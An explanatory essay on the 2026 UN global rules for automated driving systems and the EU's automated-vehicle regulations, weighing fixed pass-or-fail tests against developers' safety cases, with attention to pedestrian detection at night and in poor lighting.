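In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test methods and continuous monitoring of vehicles in service. Cars also have to record safety-relevant data and drive at least as well as a competent human driver. That benchmark is hard to apply on unlit roads, where even a competent driver may see a pedestrian in a dark coat too late. A regulator would have to decide whether the car should match the driver's eyesight or compensate for the darkness by driving more slowly.

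The forum adopted the rules as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Countries that use the first have to implement it through their own laws. The second is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text of Regulation 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, it will enter into force around the end of January 2027. UN News reported that the framework would enter into force in about a month, which is incorrect for Regulation 185.

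The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft global regulation required the ODD to describe weather and lighting, and relied on a safety case instead of a single performance measure. Regulation 185 also requires manufacturers to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind their coverage of the ODD, according to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Assessors judge the combined evidence from simulation, tracks and public roads. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, and its claim that miles driven are "not evidence" goes beyond the passages it quotes, which include real-world tests.

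After approval, manufacturers have to report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. These reports would be more useful for studying the effects of lighting if manufacturers also recorded how far their cars drove in darkness, glare and fog. Without that mileage, regulators could not calculate crash rates by lighting, as in the Tesla investigation.

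The UN framework does not cover driver assistance (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*), so a system like the one NHTSA is investigating would fall outside it. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance separately, and the European Union has extended its type-approval scheme to allow unlimited production of cars with such systems.

The EU already had its own rules for fully automated vehicles in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They combine technical requirements and tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and with reporting from vehicles in service. The current consolidated version, dated 24 March 2026, includes an amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which prepares for lifting a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type.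 The Commission is starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h.

The parking rules require the car to avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in its path. The test scenarios place an object behind bends and at the top and bottom of ramps, but do not specify the lighting for these collision tests. The approval authority may require additional conditions, and a dim multistorey car park would be an obvious one to add.

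### Fixed tests or a developer's argument?

The UN rules make the developer's safety argument central to approval. According to the meeting reports with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. Supporters of this approach argue that no fixed set of tests could suit every vehicle, from a valet-parking system to a motorway lorry. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, another law firm's summary, describes a move towards flexible, outcome-based approval in which no single validation method is sufficient.

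Fixed tests also encourage developers to prepare for the test. A car can pass every test in Standard 127 without encountering low sun, because the daylight tests exclude it and the others take place in darkness. A safety case can cover low sun, and the developer who writes it knows better than any outside tester where the system is weak.

The objection is that the developer also chooses what counts as sufficient. Suppose a company divides light into day, dusk and night, and weather into dry, rain and fog. It runs one test for each of the nine combinations and reports 100 per cent coverage. An assessor who divides night into street-lit roads, low beams, high beams and oncoming headlamps would count 18 combinations. If the company ran all three night tests under street lamps, its nine tests would cover only 50 per cent of them. A requirement for "reasonable coverage" does not determine which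 division is right.

A fixed test removes that choice. Every vehicle in the first IIHS night ratings took the same tests, so a manufacturer could not improve its rating by changing the definition of night. A test result is also much easier to check than a safety case with 34 items of evidence for one pedestrian in daylight.

National regulators differ in their approaches. China told the UN forum that its own rules would add more detailed provisions to the global draft. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721, will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the United States, NHTSA (2026) is considering a chapter on safety cases in updated voluntary guidance. The motoring federation FIA supports the UN rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) presents them as the start of an evolving framework,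 not as a definitive validation of the technology.

The EU's parking rules combine the two approaches. The manufacturer selects relevant scenarios from a list, and the approval authority sets the pass-or-fail criteria and can add scenarios. But the manufacturer also specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. If that definition excluded small children, the car could pass every collision test without showing that it would stop for them.

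For pedestrians on unlit roads, the case for a fixed minimum test is strong because the hazard is well known and a track can reproduce it. The developer's argument would then have to cover what the test leaves out, such as unusual clothing, oncoming headlamps and the effects of an update. Regulators would need enough data to check that argument themselves. Anyone can find the problem with SMIRK's road worker because Borg and colleagues published the counts for each group. Commercial developers rarely publish such data, and most of Tesla's answers to NHTSA are not public.
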